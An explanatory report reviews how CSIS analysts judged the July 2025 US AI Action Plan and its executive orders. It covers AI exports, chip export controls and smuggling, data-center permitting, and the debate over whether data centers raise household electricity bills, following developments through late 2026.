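# How CSIS analysts assessed America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

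## The plan, the CSIS analysts and their overall verdict

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, sets out what the second Trump administration wanted federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence. President Trump signed three executive orders on AI the same day. Over the following weeks, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, assessed the plan and the orders in short commentaries, a public interview with the plan's lead official, podcasts and a report on biosecurity. CSIS takes no institutional positions, and its analysts did not all agree about the plan.

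### From the January order to the plan

Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. On January 23, he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). They also had to identify agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way, so that the agencies could suspend or rescind them. The 180 days ran out on July 22, and the plan appeared the next day under the names of the three advisers, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks; and Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state.

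Kratsios described the drafting a week later, in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He said that during the transition, Trump's advisers had debated whether to write another AI strategy and decided they wanted actions instead. OSTP's request for public comment drew about 10,000 responses, from AI companies, banks, civil society groups and Hollywood stars. CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and emerging technology, found many of the respondents' recommendations in the finished text. The plan notably leaves out immigration, which Google and many others had raised.

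The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) groups its proposals under three "pillars". The first, on innovation, takes up 15 of the 30 subsections and covers deregulation, open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), scientific research, workers, and the use of AI in industry and government. The second, on infrastructure, covers data centers, electricity, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third, on international diplomacy and security, covers exports of American AI to allies, tighter controls on what rivals can buy, security testing of the most advanced models, and biosecurity.

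Each subsection ends in a list headed "Recommended Policy Actions", and the heading is accurate. The plan has no legal force of its own. The three orders do bind agencies, and they turn some of the recommendations into instructions:

- In *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Trump directs agencies to speed up permits and environmental reviews for large data centers and the equipment they depend on, to offer federal land, and to find financial support for the projects.
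- In *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), he gives the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program that selects "full-stack" packages (chips, cloud services, models, applications and security tools sold as one offer) for federal backing abroad.
- In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he restricts agencies to buying language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

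The third order shows the difference most clearly. The plan covers the idea in one bullet, which recommends new procurement guidelines without setting a date. The order gives the White House budget office 120 days to issue guidance, after which agencies have 90 days to adopt procedures. Agencies' contracts must also make a vendor pay the cost of removing its model if the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance. However, an executive order cannot appropriate money, and all three orders include the standard clause making them subject to the availability of appropriations.

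Accounts of the plan differ on how many actions it contains. Good Morning America (2025) reported "over 90". Navin Girishankar (2025), in *Experts React*, CSIS's collection of commentaries, also wrote of more than 90, but the collection's introduction gives "over 100 recommendations". The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by another Washington think tank, uses 103. The totals most likely differ because the White House did not number the actions and some bullets contain more than one, so the total depends on whether people count bullets or instructions. For example, a single bullet on the Federal Trade Commission calls for a review of the agency's past investigations and then, in a second sentence, of its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions.

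### Who spoke, and from where

CSIS expanded *Experts React* on July 29, 2025, and the final version has twelve contributors.

| Contributor | Position at CSIS in July 2025 | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navin Girishankar | President, Economic Security and Technology Department | The plan as a whole |
| James Lewis | Senior adviser (non-resident), Economic Security and Technology Department | The plan as a whole |
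| Matt Pearl | Director, Strategic Technologies Program | White House coordination |
| Kirti Gupta | Senior adviser (non-resident), Renewing American Innovation | The export and data-center orders |
| Sujai Shivakumar | Director, Renewing American Innovation | AI in scientific research |
| Philip Luck | Director, Economics Program | Workers |
| Leslie Abrahams | Deputy director, Energy Security and Climate Change Program | Electricity costs |
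| Erin Murphy | Deputy director, Chair on India and Emerging Asia Economics | Development finance |
| Matthew Borman | Senior technical expert (non-resident), Economic Security and Technology Department | Export controls |
| Noam Unger and Madeleine McLean | Director and program manager, Sustainable Development and Resilience Initiative | Developing countries |
| Carol Kuntz | Adjunct fellow (non-resident), Strategic Technologies Program | Errors in AI systems |

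None of them wrote for the Wadhwani AI Center, the CSIS program devoted to AI policy, although it is part of Girishankar's department. The center responded separately. Gregory Allen, then its senior adviser, interviewed Kratsios before an audience on July 30 and mentioned a forthcoming paper, which CSIS published in August as *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. The August episodes of *The AI Policy Podcast*, which Allen hosted for CSIS, dealt mostly with chip sales to China.

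In November CSIS (2025) announced a new director for the center, Aalok Mehta, who had worked on AI policy at Google and OpenAI. He later criticized the administration's moves against state AI laws in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. Allen announced his departure from CSIS in April 2026. The main written assessments of the whole plan from the summer of 2025 are those by Girishankar and Lewis. The closest equivalent from the AI center is what Allen said on stage.

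### High marks for ambition, doubts about execution

Girishankar gave the plan "high marks for its ambition". He liked its emphasis on speed and its attention to everything AI depends on, from electricity to export markets. He expected early successes, mainly because hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft that run very large cloud data centers) already had the people, money and willingness to invest. He described the plan as a bet that deregulation would deliver "innovation with safety, productivity with job growth", and American dominance together with lasting alliances.

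He then named five challenges in carrying out the plan: tariffs and changing chip rules that make the supply of components unpredictable; a demand for labor that the country cannot meet without a new approach to immigration; job losses and other uneven economic effects; export-finance powers that are scattered across agencies and too small for the task; and the need for the White House to coordinate all this strategically.

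Only the last two items, scattered powers and weak coordination, concern execution, or how well the government carries out what it has decided to do. Tariffs and immigration are separate policies set elsewhere in the administration, and an agency could carry out every recommendation in the plan without addressing either. Job displacement could grow worse if the plan succeeds.

Lewis was more favorable. He wrote that the plan "should be welcomed", partly because it does not dwell on AI risks that he considers often imaginary. He objected only to the order on "woke" AI, which he called unnecessary and guessed was a concession in some internal political trade. Kuntz was the least enthusiastic of the group. She thought competition with China was a worthy focus, but read the orders as a signal that everyone else who could shape AI in the public interest needed to start doing so.

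Several of the specialists approved of the plan's direction but doubted that it was large enough. Shivakumar gave the example of self-driving laboratories, where AI and robots generate and test hypotheses in a continuous loop. He wrote that the United States was spending less than $50 million on such labs, with no directed program, while Canada had committed $200 million to a single hub in Toronto. By August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, the National Science Foundation had announced a $400 million national network of "programmable cloud laboratories", which sounds close to what Shivakumar had asked for.

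Allen's praise was for the plan's form. He had worked on strategy at the Defense Department, and he told Kratsios that the typical government strategy is "a list of nice things that they wish would happen". He said this one named things the government would actually do and showed a willingness to accept tradeoffs. The setting is reason to discount this praise somewhat. Allen was hosting Kratsios, the official responsible for the plan and a colleague from the first Trump administration, at an event that CSIS's president, John Hamre, introduced as something to celebrate. Allen did ask some awkward questions, including why American companies need help with exports when foreign buyers are already lining up.

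The plan's text partly supports his view. Four of the five actions listed under "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" begin with the name of the office in charge, a detail many strategies leave out, but none of the five has a deadline.

### Who should run it

Three of the commentators, Girishankar, Gupta and Pearl, ended by warning that everything would depend on implementation. To address this, Girishankar called for "a reimagined role" for the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, the two White House bodies that coordinate security and economic policy, to align the agencies with one another and with private companies.

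Pearl thought the choice of body mattered less. What he wanted to know was whether the president would fully empower a capable White House team to convene the agencies and reach decisions, and whether those decisions would be final, so that companies and allies could adjust to them. He set this against China, which he expected to be consistent and coordinated. (He also complained that China got only two offhand mentions in the documents. That undersells the plan, which has a whole subsection on countering Chinese influence in international bodies and recommends testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.)

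Hamre and Allen both assumed that the White House had to lead. At the July 30 event, Hamre described the departments as columns, some as old as the republic, and said the White House was needed because AI cuts across all of them. Allen's example was that the plan would connect the intelligence agencies to the enforcement of export controls. He had urged this for years and thought no single department could have brought it about.

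Such ideas are hard to carry out because, as the export order shows, the work is divided among many agencies. Commerce selects the packages after consulting State, Defense, Energy and OSTP. A separate group chaired by the secretary of state then coordinates the financing, and other agencies provide the loans and insurance.

A later order offers some evidence on the two men's disagreement. In May 2026 the White House called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity, which Trump then issued on June 2. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that the Treasury Department leads the order's new clearinghouse for cyber threats, while the National Cyber Director and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, which hold much of the government's expertise, are only consulted. The White House chief of staff has a role in designating which advanced models the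 order covers. So authority went to people the president trusted, whatever their office, and outsiders had to wait for a settled decision. This fits Pearl's framing of the problem better than Girishankar's. It also suggests that whoever holds the authority should have ready access to the expertise, a condition neither of them spelled out.

### The record after one year

The Wilson Center audit provides a rough test of the warning about execution. It found that, as of August 27, 2026, the administration had completed a public administrative output for seven of the 103 recommendations, partially implemented 54, and was still working on nine. The remaining 33 were "not publicly verifiable", though the administration may have acted on some of them, since some security work may be secret.

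The auditors conclude that a majority of the recommendations have made progress, and the first two groups together make up 59 percent. But this finding depends heavily on what they count as progress, which is mostly guidance, requests for information, calls for proposals, task forces, purchasing arrangements, site selections and regulatory proceedings. Even the seven completed items are outputs of this kind, though some are substantial. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, has published evaluations of several Chinese systems, and agencies can now buy commercial AI on terms negotiated for the whole government. The auditors also credit the plan with some work that was already under way. For example, the Energy Department had identified 16 possible data-center sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came out.

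The list of undelivered items is longer. The audit could not trace any completed data centers or added electricity to the plan. It found little evidence that the new programs had trained workers or improved government purchasing, and no sign of the enforcement mechanisms the plan had requested for biosecurity. Kratsios had told Allen that he would judge the infrastructure effort by the time from a developer's first application to approval and the start of construction. The audit found no reduction in that time yet. The government also had not created the market the plan proposed, where buyers could purchase computing power like a commodity. Nvidia and six financial institutions announced their own preliminary agreements on financing computing infrastructure in August 2026, roughly as Girishankar had expected early successes to happen.

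The auditors think the plan's approach is right, and they blame the slow construction on how hard it has become to build anything in America. As the CSIS analysts had predicted, the auditors find that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where success depends on construction, money from Congress, sustained coordination between agencies, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. The auditors suggest that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations.

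It is harder to tell how much of the shortfall comes from poor coordination, because a year is a short time to build a data center or a power line. The export program is a clearer test, since its first step is for officials to choose among applications. Commerce had received 78 applications, but thirteen months after the order it had not publicly named any priority packages.

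## Exporting American AI and controlling chip sales

The plan calls for spreading American AI to as many countries as possible while keeping the best chips out of China's reach. On November 16, 2026, nearly sixteen months after President Trump ordered the export program, the Commerce Department named its first priority export packages and tightened the rules on selling AI chips abroad. The CSIS analysts mostly liked the aim of exporting American AI but worried about how the government would pay for the program and run it. They disagreed more fundamentally about chip controls, including whether they preserve the American lead at all.

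### From proposal to sale

Under Executive Order 14320, published in the Federal Register on July 28, 2025, the process starts with a public call for proposals. Groups of companies respond with full-stack packages, which must include the pipelines and labeling systems that prepare data for the models. The companies must name their target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centers. They also list the federal help they want.

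Once Commerce has picked the priority packages, the Export-Import Bank can make or guarantee loans to support them. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that lends to and invests in projects abroad, can take equity stakes and insure against political risk. The Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies. The State Department's job is to encourage foreign governments to adopt rules that suit American AI.

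Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's note, dates the launch to October 21, 2025, the order's 90-day deadline. At launch, however, Commerce was asking for information rather than proposals, and the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* page shows that the agency extended this phase in November at industry's request. The call for proposals ran from April 1 to June 30, 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused.

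Commerce also loosened the order's requirement that every proposal include the full stack. The department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium covers every layer and keeps a standing offer open to buyers worldwide. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a single deal and supplies only the layers that deal needs.

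IANS (2026), in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, quoted a Commerce official, David Fogel, as saying that the 78 applications were three times what the department had expected. Of these, Commerce has so far chosen 33, as Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported. American commercial diplomats will offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu". (The administration now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write AI, so the official name is the American SI Exports Program.)

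### The lesson of Huawei

Kratsios traced the idea of bundling to the first Trump administration, when he traveled the world trying to persuade other governments to "rip and replace" equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. He told the CSIS audience that Western equipment was better, at least in the early years, but ministers still would not buy it because the United States could not put together a suitable package. An American company's technology chief can make cloud vendors compete and then shop for models and applications, while a technology minister abroad often knows only that the country wants AI for its citizens.

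Allen made the same point by contrast with China, saying that Chinese companies offer turnkey systems while America had in effect promised customers that its parts were better and left them to do the assembly. Kratsios agreed, but thought financing mattered more than simplicity. The Export-Import Bank and the DFC know how to finance a plane or a port, and he wanted them to learn to finance chips and algorithms too.

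This account fits buyers who cannot assemble a system or pay for one, but it fits other buyers less well, as Allen's question about the buyers already lining up implied. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) similarly urged the administration not to use the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 packages, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The largest sales may not need the program's loans either. The deal described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) covers tens of billions of dollars of American chips, and Qatar is a wealthy country.

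Kratsios bases his security argument on government data. He expects governments to feed tax records, health records and even campsite permits into the models that run public services, and he said it would be "a huge problem" if those models were not American. The order also aims to reduce other countries' dependence on AI "developed by our adversaries". Neither explains exactly how a foreign government's reliance on a Chinese model would harm the United States. Presumably Beijing could gain access to the data of America's partners, or leverage over those partners, which is what American officials feared from Huawei. That worry is plausible, but it also gives every government a reason to be wary of foreign models, including American ones.

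Lewis made a more economic case, arguing that other countries will develop AI with or without American help, so the strategic task is to make sure American companies capture the growing world market for AI services and infrastructure before Chinese competitors do. In his view, the country that leads in building AI will be at the center of the global economy.

Pearl was certain that China was the motive, though the documents rarely mention it and the export order never does. He saw the export packages as an alternative to America's "only true competitor in AI". He also linked the plan's support for open models and stronger cybersecurity to the recent release of the Chinese model DeepSeek and to the Salt Typhoon hacks, which American officials blame on China.

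### Money, power supplies and poorer countries

Girishankar called the packages innovative but thought the financing lacked ambition. He wanted a much larger "American AI stack fund" that would combine money from the DFC and the hyperscalers. He also wanted DFC projects to have an explicit link to American companies, and the World Bank to follow American AI standards in its projects in developing countries.

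The government has partly addressed his complaint that the necessary powers are scattered across agencies. According to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) page, Commerce is setting up a center to serve as the main national gateway for these exports. That could give companies a single place to go, although separate agencies would still hold the lending powers. Tariff volatility, another of his worries, is harder to fix from within the program. An exporter that cannot predict the cost of imported components will struggle to quote a firm price for a data center that takes years to build.

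Murphy found that the DFC's legal limits fit poorly with the plan. As she described it, the 2018 law that created the agency lets it invest in low- and lower-middle-income countries, in projects that serve development, make commercial sense and are led by private companies. Such deals are "few and far between" in many of these countries. But the agency has some relevant experience, having supported data centers in Africa, solar power in India and transmission lines in Mozambique.

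Congress had to renew the DFC's authority by October 2025, and Murphy hoped it would also raise the agency's spending cap, make equity investments easier and widen the list of eligible countries. Congress missed the deadline but made all three changes that December in the annual defense authorization act, which extends the agency through 2031 and raises the cap from $60 billion to $205 billion. The act addresses much of her legal concern, but it does nothing to create viable projects in poor countries, and the freedom to invest in richer ones may draw the agency toward easier deals there.

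Unger and McLean worried about those poorer countries. They wrote that the order ignores how little electricity, infrastructure and digital training many potential partners have, and a package built around data centers is of little use without reliable power. They also saw rising demand for "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that a country builds and controls itself. Local developers already use American models such as ChatGPT and Llama to make tutoring chatbots and tools that advise farmers. Unger and McLean wanted the United States to strengthen such partnerships, and planned to watch whether the exported platforms would let local developers adapt the models. The buyers they had in mind want parts they can modify, but Kratsios was offering to spare buyers that work. On-demand consortia could help, since they can supply a few layers and leave the rest to the customer.

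Unger and McLean also doubted that the government still had the right people. USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had spent 15 years building expertise in working with Silicon Valley but lost much of it when the administration dismantled its programs. The State Department, which has to write the export strategy, was reorganizing at the same time and planned to close its office for critical and emerging technologies. In July 2026, IANS reported that officials were warning that Commerce and State had too few staff for their growing work in commercial diplomacy.

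### Do the controls work?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The plan proposed stricter enforcement. It also called for new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, in addition to complete systems, according to *America's AI Action Plan Pillar 3*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk.

Lewis wrote that technology denial and export controls "won't preserve the U.S. lead", though he accepted "reasonable restraints on chip manufacturing". Allen was much keener on export controls. When Kratsios praised the first Trump administration's restrictions on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, Allen called them the "highest return on investment export control in the whole story". The two may mostly agree about chipmaking machines but differ more on how much controls can achieve overall.

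Allen particularly praised the plan's focus on components, which matters because a Chinese company that cannot buy a machine might buy the parts and build its own. Kratsios added that American parts inside a machine can give Washington legal grounds to control the whole machine. Allen also praised the plan's role for intelligence agencies in enforcement, which he said they had played during the Cold War and dropped in the 1990s.

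Girishankar objected that the administration had changed controls on advanced chips "without a full reassessment of national security risks". He wrote that this left American companies unsure what to expect, and that the plan did not address the problem. He was probably referring to two decisions. In May 2025, the administration announced that it would rescind President Biden's "diffusion rule", which had capped chip sales to many countries. In July, it agreed to license sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, after restricting them earlier in the year.

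The first decision left the kind of gap he feared. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the rollback made it unclear whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, did not confirm until May 31, 2026 that they did, under a requirement dating from 2023. By then, Quartz (2026) reported, people were asking whether Chinese AI companies had been getting advanced processors through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

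### The H20, smuggling and what followed

At the July 30 event, Allen asked Kratsios how stricter enforcement fit with selling the H20 to China. Kratsios replied that the highest-end chips would stay out of China and that this was not "a free-for-all sale", because BIS would weigh each license application. Allen asked whether the usual bar on military and intelligence buyers would apply. Kratsios said only that one could imagine BIS contemplating it.

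Allen then cited a *Financial Times* report of more than $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips that year, and asked how anyone could be confident that a customer was not a Chinese front company. Kratsios thought physical smuggling got too much attention. He said that AI servers come in racks that weigh tons, unlike "a bag of diamonds", and that inspectors can count them. To address Chinese companies training models in data centers elsewhere, he proposed requiring data-center operators to verify who their customers are, and monitoring for very large training runs, which he considered easy to flag.

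He may have worried too little about the racks. In March 2026, an episode of CSIS's AI podcast covered a chip-smuggling indictment involving Super Micro, a server maker. Front companies have also proved a serious problem. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and said some of the chips may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the November 16 chip rule the first policy response to the resulting scandal, during which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

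The rule follows the remedy Kratsios had outlined. It aims to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, and requires data centers and chip exporters to check who owns or controls their customers. It also requires new licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a higher risk of diversion. The rule addresses Allen's question more than fifteen months after he asked it.

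Over the same period, the administration allowed China to buy better chips. The H20 arrangement gave the government 15 percent of the revenue, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025). In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for 25 percent. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the 25 percent to a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved licenses for such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

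*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described H200 deliveries to China in July as negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but in November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) points to limits imposed by Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. Lewis's claim about denial is hard to judge from this episode because, by the end, China was keeping out chips that Washington had agreed to sell.

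### Borman's ten questions

Borman offered almost no commentary on the plan but listed ten questions about how the export program and the chip controls would work. The list has proved to be a useful checklist. The table combines his three questions about chipmaking tools and components.

| Question | Answer by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Will Commerce process chip licenses while it evaluates packages? | Yes, at least for China. Nvidia was shipping licensed H200s there before Commerce had named any packages. |
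| Will it hold applications until location verification is ready? | Apparently not all of them, given the same shipments. |
| Will an approved package still need an export license? | Yes, where the rules require one. The U.S. Department of Commerce offers approved consortia priority in license reviews, not an exemption. |
| Will the proposal period reopen for later projects? | Yes, in a different form. Stan gives November 30, 2026 as the opening date for on-demand applications. |
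| Can chips verify their location without losing performance or security? | Unsettled. |
| Does Commerce have the resources for closer monitoring? | Doubtful. |
| Has Commerce identified the foreign tools and components that matter most to Chinese chipmaking, and can it control them? | Unclear. The chip measures of January, May and November 2026 deal mainly with sales of chips. |
| Have talks with allies on matching controls resumed? | Unclear. |

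The answer on licenses means that export promotion can conflict with chip controls. A consortium that wants to build in Malaysia or Brazil could win the government's endorsement and still have to wait for a license under the rule that Commerce issued the same day. Commerce made that rule without prior notice or comment and gave companies with pending sales 90 days to obtain the new licenses. Girishankar had complained about unpredictability when the administration was mostly loosening controls, but the complaint applies equally to this tightening.

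The plan directed agencies only to "explore" location verification with industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025). The technique would help against smuggling, since it could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had ended up in China. It would do much less about a Chinese company renting chips in a Malaysian data center, because those chips are where they are supposed to be. To address that, the government needs to know who the customer is, which the November rule is meant to establish.

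Checking customers takes staff, and Kratsios had acknowledged that even the best controls fail if enforcers lack resources. The checks also depend on how managers use the staff they have. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed employees to speed up H200 approvals. The bureau now also has to review licenses for five more countries and prioritize applications from the 33 chosen consortia.

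## Data centers, electricity and workers

Kratsios told the CSIS audience that American hyperscalers had enough chips for the next couple of years. He agreed with Allen's suggestion that the real bottlenecks were electricians and permits. Executive Order 14318 aims to speed up permitting for data centers. The CSIS analysts who wrote about the order all wanted faster construction, but Leslie Abrahams thought the order would leave households paying for the tech companies' electricity.

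### The permitting order

The order, as published in the Federal Register, covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, roughly what 80,000 American homes use. It also covers what they depend on, such as transmission lines, chips, and equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power. The list does not mention wind or solar.

A project can qualify for help by having at least $500 million in private capital, adding more than 100 megawatts of demand, protecting national security, or winning a designation from one of four cabinet secretaries. Gupta wrongly described the $500 million as a requirement for every project. Since the order covers only data centers that exceed 100 megawatts, practically every one qualifies by size. The $500 million threshold matters mainly for chip factories, power plants and other supporting projects.

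The Interior and Energy Departments must offer sites on federal land, and the Defense Department can lease land on military bases. The Commerce Department must start a financial support program, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output.

The order is also meant to shorten environmental reviews. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency usually has to study a project's environmental effects before approving or funding it. The agency can skip the detailed study if the project falls under a categorical exclusion, a type of action the agency has decided normally has no significant effect. Agencies had ten days to list existing exclusions that could help data centers, and a White House council coordinates the writing of new ones. Federal funding for less than half of a project's cost generally no longer triggers a review by itself.

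Kratsios chose to measure success by the time from application to the start of construction. This is a sensible way to judge permitting, but it leaves out how much power the projects add and who pays for it. By late August 2026 the administration had selected sites, but the Wilson Center's auditors had seen no reduction in the time from application to construction.

Gupta called slow permitting and construction "a domestic bottleneck" and thought the order tied the country's technological competitiveness directly to its security. Lewis blamed "NIMBYism", or local opposition to building, and thought clearing regulatory obstacles was essential.

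Lewis was right about the opposition, which has since grown. About 70 percent of Americans oppose having a data center near them, and in July 2026 New York's governor banned the construction of large ones for a year. But the federal order offers only a limited remedy, because a developer building on private land with private money may need few federal approvals and still have to win over a zoning board and a utility. Residents are also unlikely to drop their objections if they expect higher electricity bills.

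### Abrahams's objection

Abrahams agreed that electricity was a bottleneck for AI and that the country needed faster permitting. But she expected AI to be only the first of several sources of new demand. With new factories and the switch to electric vehicles and heating, American demand for electricity could as much as double by 2050. She therefore wanted a plan for the whole grid, without special treatment for one industry.

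She objects that developers save money through discounted federal land and quick permits, while their data centers still need new power plants and lines, which utilities usually fund by charging all their customers. The order also steers public loans and grants toward AI projects and away from projects that could relieve grid congestion more cheaply. Hyperscalers can afford to pay for their own electricity and have strong reasons to do so. But the order doesn't require them to finance the plants and lines they need, so costs and the risk of outages could shift to households and small businesses.

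An invented example shows how spreading a data center's grid costs across all customers raises household bills. Suppose a utility's grid costs $300 million a year and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the grid charge is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours pays $300 a year. A new data center adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand and needs equipment costing $120 million a year. If the utility spreads the new total of $420 million over all 12 billion kilowatt-hours, the charge rises to 3.5 cents and the household pays $350. The data center pays $70 million, which is $50 million less than its equipment costs, and the other customers pay the difference.

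Some of her account goes beyond the order's text. The order does not mention a discount on land, and the Defense Department has to lease its sites competitively. The order also does not explicitly take money from other energy projects, but those projects would probably get less because it provides no new money and directs agencies to find existing support that AI projects could use. She was right that the order has no guardrails. Trump cannot set electricity rates, but he could have offered federal land and loans only to developers who agreed to pay for their own grid equipment.

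Special contracts between utilities and data centers may not solve the problem either. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that regulators can hardly verify a utility's claim that such a contract protects other customers, because assigning shared costs to a single customer depends on debatable accounting.

### Have households paid?

Researchers who have studied the years up to 2024 disagree even about whether data centers raised or lowered household rates.

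In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimated that the growth of data centers between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's rates by 6 percent. They attribute this to the grid's large fixed costs, which fall per kilowatt-hour when sales rise. In the invented example, if the new equipment had cost only $30 million a year, the charge would have fallen to 2.75 cents and the household would have saved $25.

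Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, so a simple comparison between states could be misleading. Watten and his coauthors therefore used the miles of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave each state. This mileage helps predict where data centers went, and the researchers argue that it has no other connection to recent electricity prices once they account for population and the size of the economy. That assumption is hard to check, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

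*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found that the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 raised residential electricity rates by 2.1 percent. The results fit Abrahams's account well. Utilities invested more, and regulators allowed them to earn returns on a larger stock of equipment. The increases occurred mainly at investor-owned utilities and were smaller where the grid came to be used more fully.

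Even the estimates that show an increase are mostly modest. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, described a working paper by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, who attribute about 4 percent of the rise in residential prices between 2020 and 2025 to new data centers. That comes to $1.70 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The researchers found an increase from data centers that rent space to other businesses, but no discernible increase from those owned by the big technology companies, or hyperscalers. The finding on hyperscalers counts against the title of Abrahams's commentary, "Powering Hyperscalers at Ratepayers' Expense".

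It may be too early to tell whether data centers will raise electric bills. Rutgers' *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not. Yet." Utilities pass on the cost of new equipment slowly, and some increases in the Rutgers study appeared only four to five years after a data center opened. At that pace, a data center that opens in 2027 might not raise bills until 2031 or later.

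Future increases could also be much larger, because developers now want far more power. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled 371 announced projects in Texas. In one representative case, the projects raise household costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly ten times the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate. The real increase may be smaller, since developers will not build everything they announce.

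About two thirds of the modeled increase comes from higher wholesale electricity prices and a third from transmission charges. So making developers pay for power lines, the remedy that most politicians discuss, would leave most of the increase in place. Allowing new gas plants near the data centers reduces the increase to 0.92 cents, which supports Abrahams's demand that developers finance generation as well as transmission.

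The evidence only partly supports her warning. Data centers have not clearly raised household bills much so far, and none of these studies isolates the effect of the order. But the mechanism she described is real, and the risk is growing as demand catches up with supply.

### Who pays now

The administration adopted much of her principle seven months after she wrote. The Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), Trump's proclamation of March 4, announced that seven technology companies had promised to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need and to pay for all the grid upgrades that serve them. The companies also promised to pay for this infrastructure whether or not they use the electricity, which protects other customers if a data center closes or needs less power than expected.

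The pledge is close to the safeguard Abrahams found missing, but it is voluntary. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* that energy market experts did not expect the pledge to shield households.

Boak and Daly (2026) report in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed the pledge by July. A lawyer for a California consumer group complained that some of the tech companies that signed were opposing state legislation that would force them to keep their promises.

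Binding rules have come mainly from the states. Florida's governor signed a law in May 2026 that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses. Dozens of other legislatures and utility commissions have moved to make data centers pay for their power, including new plants or lines. By July, a U.S. House committee had approved a bipartisan bill that would make data centers pay for grid upgrades.

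The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has moved more slowly on the question of who pays. On June 18, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. In its order to PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from Virginia to Illinois, FERC asked how the operator will limit the shifting of costs to other customers, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order did not address who should pay for network upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

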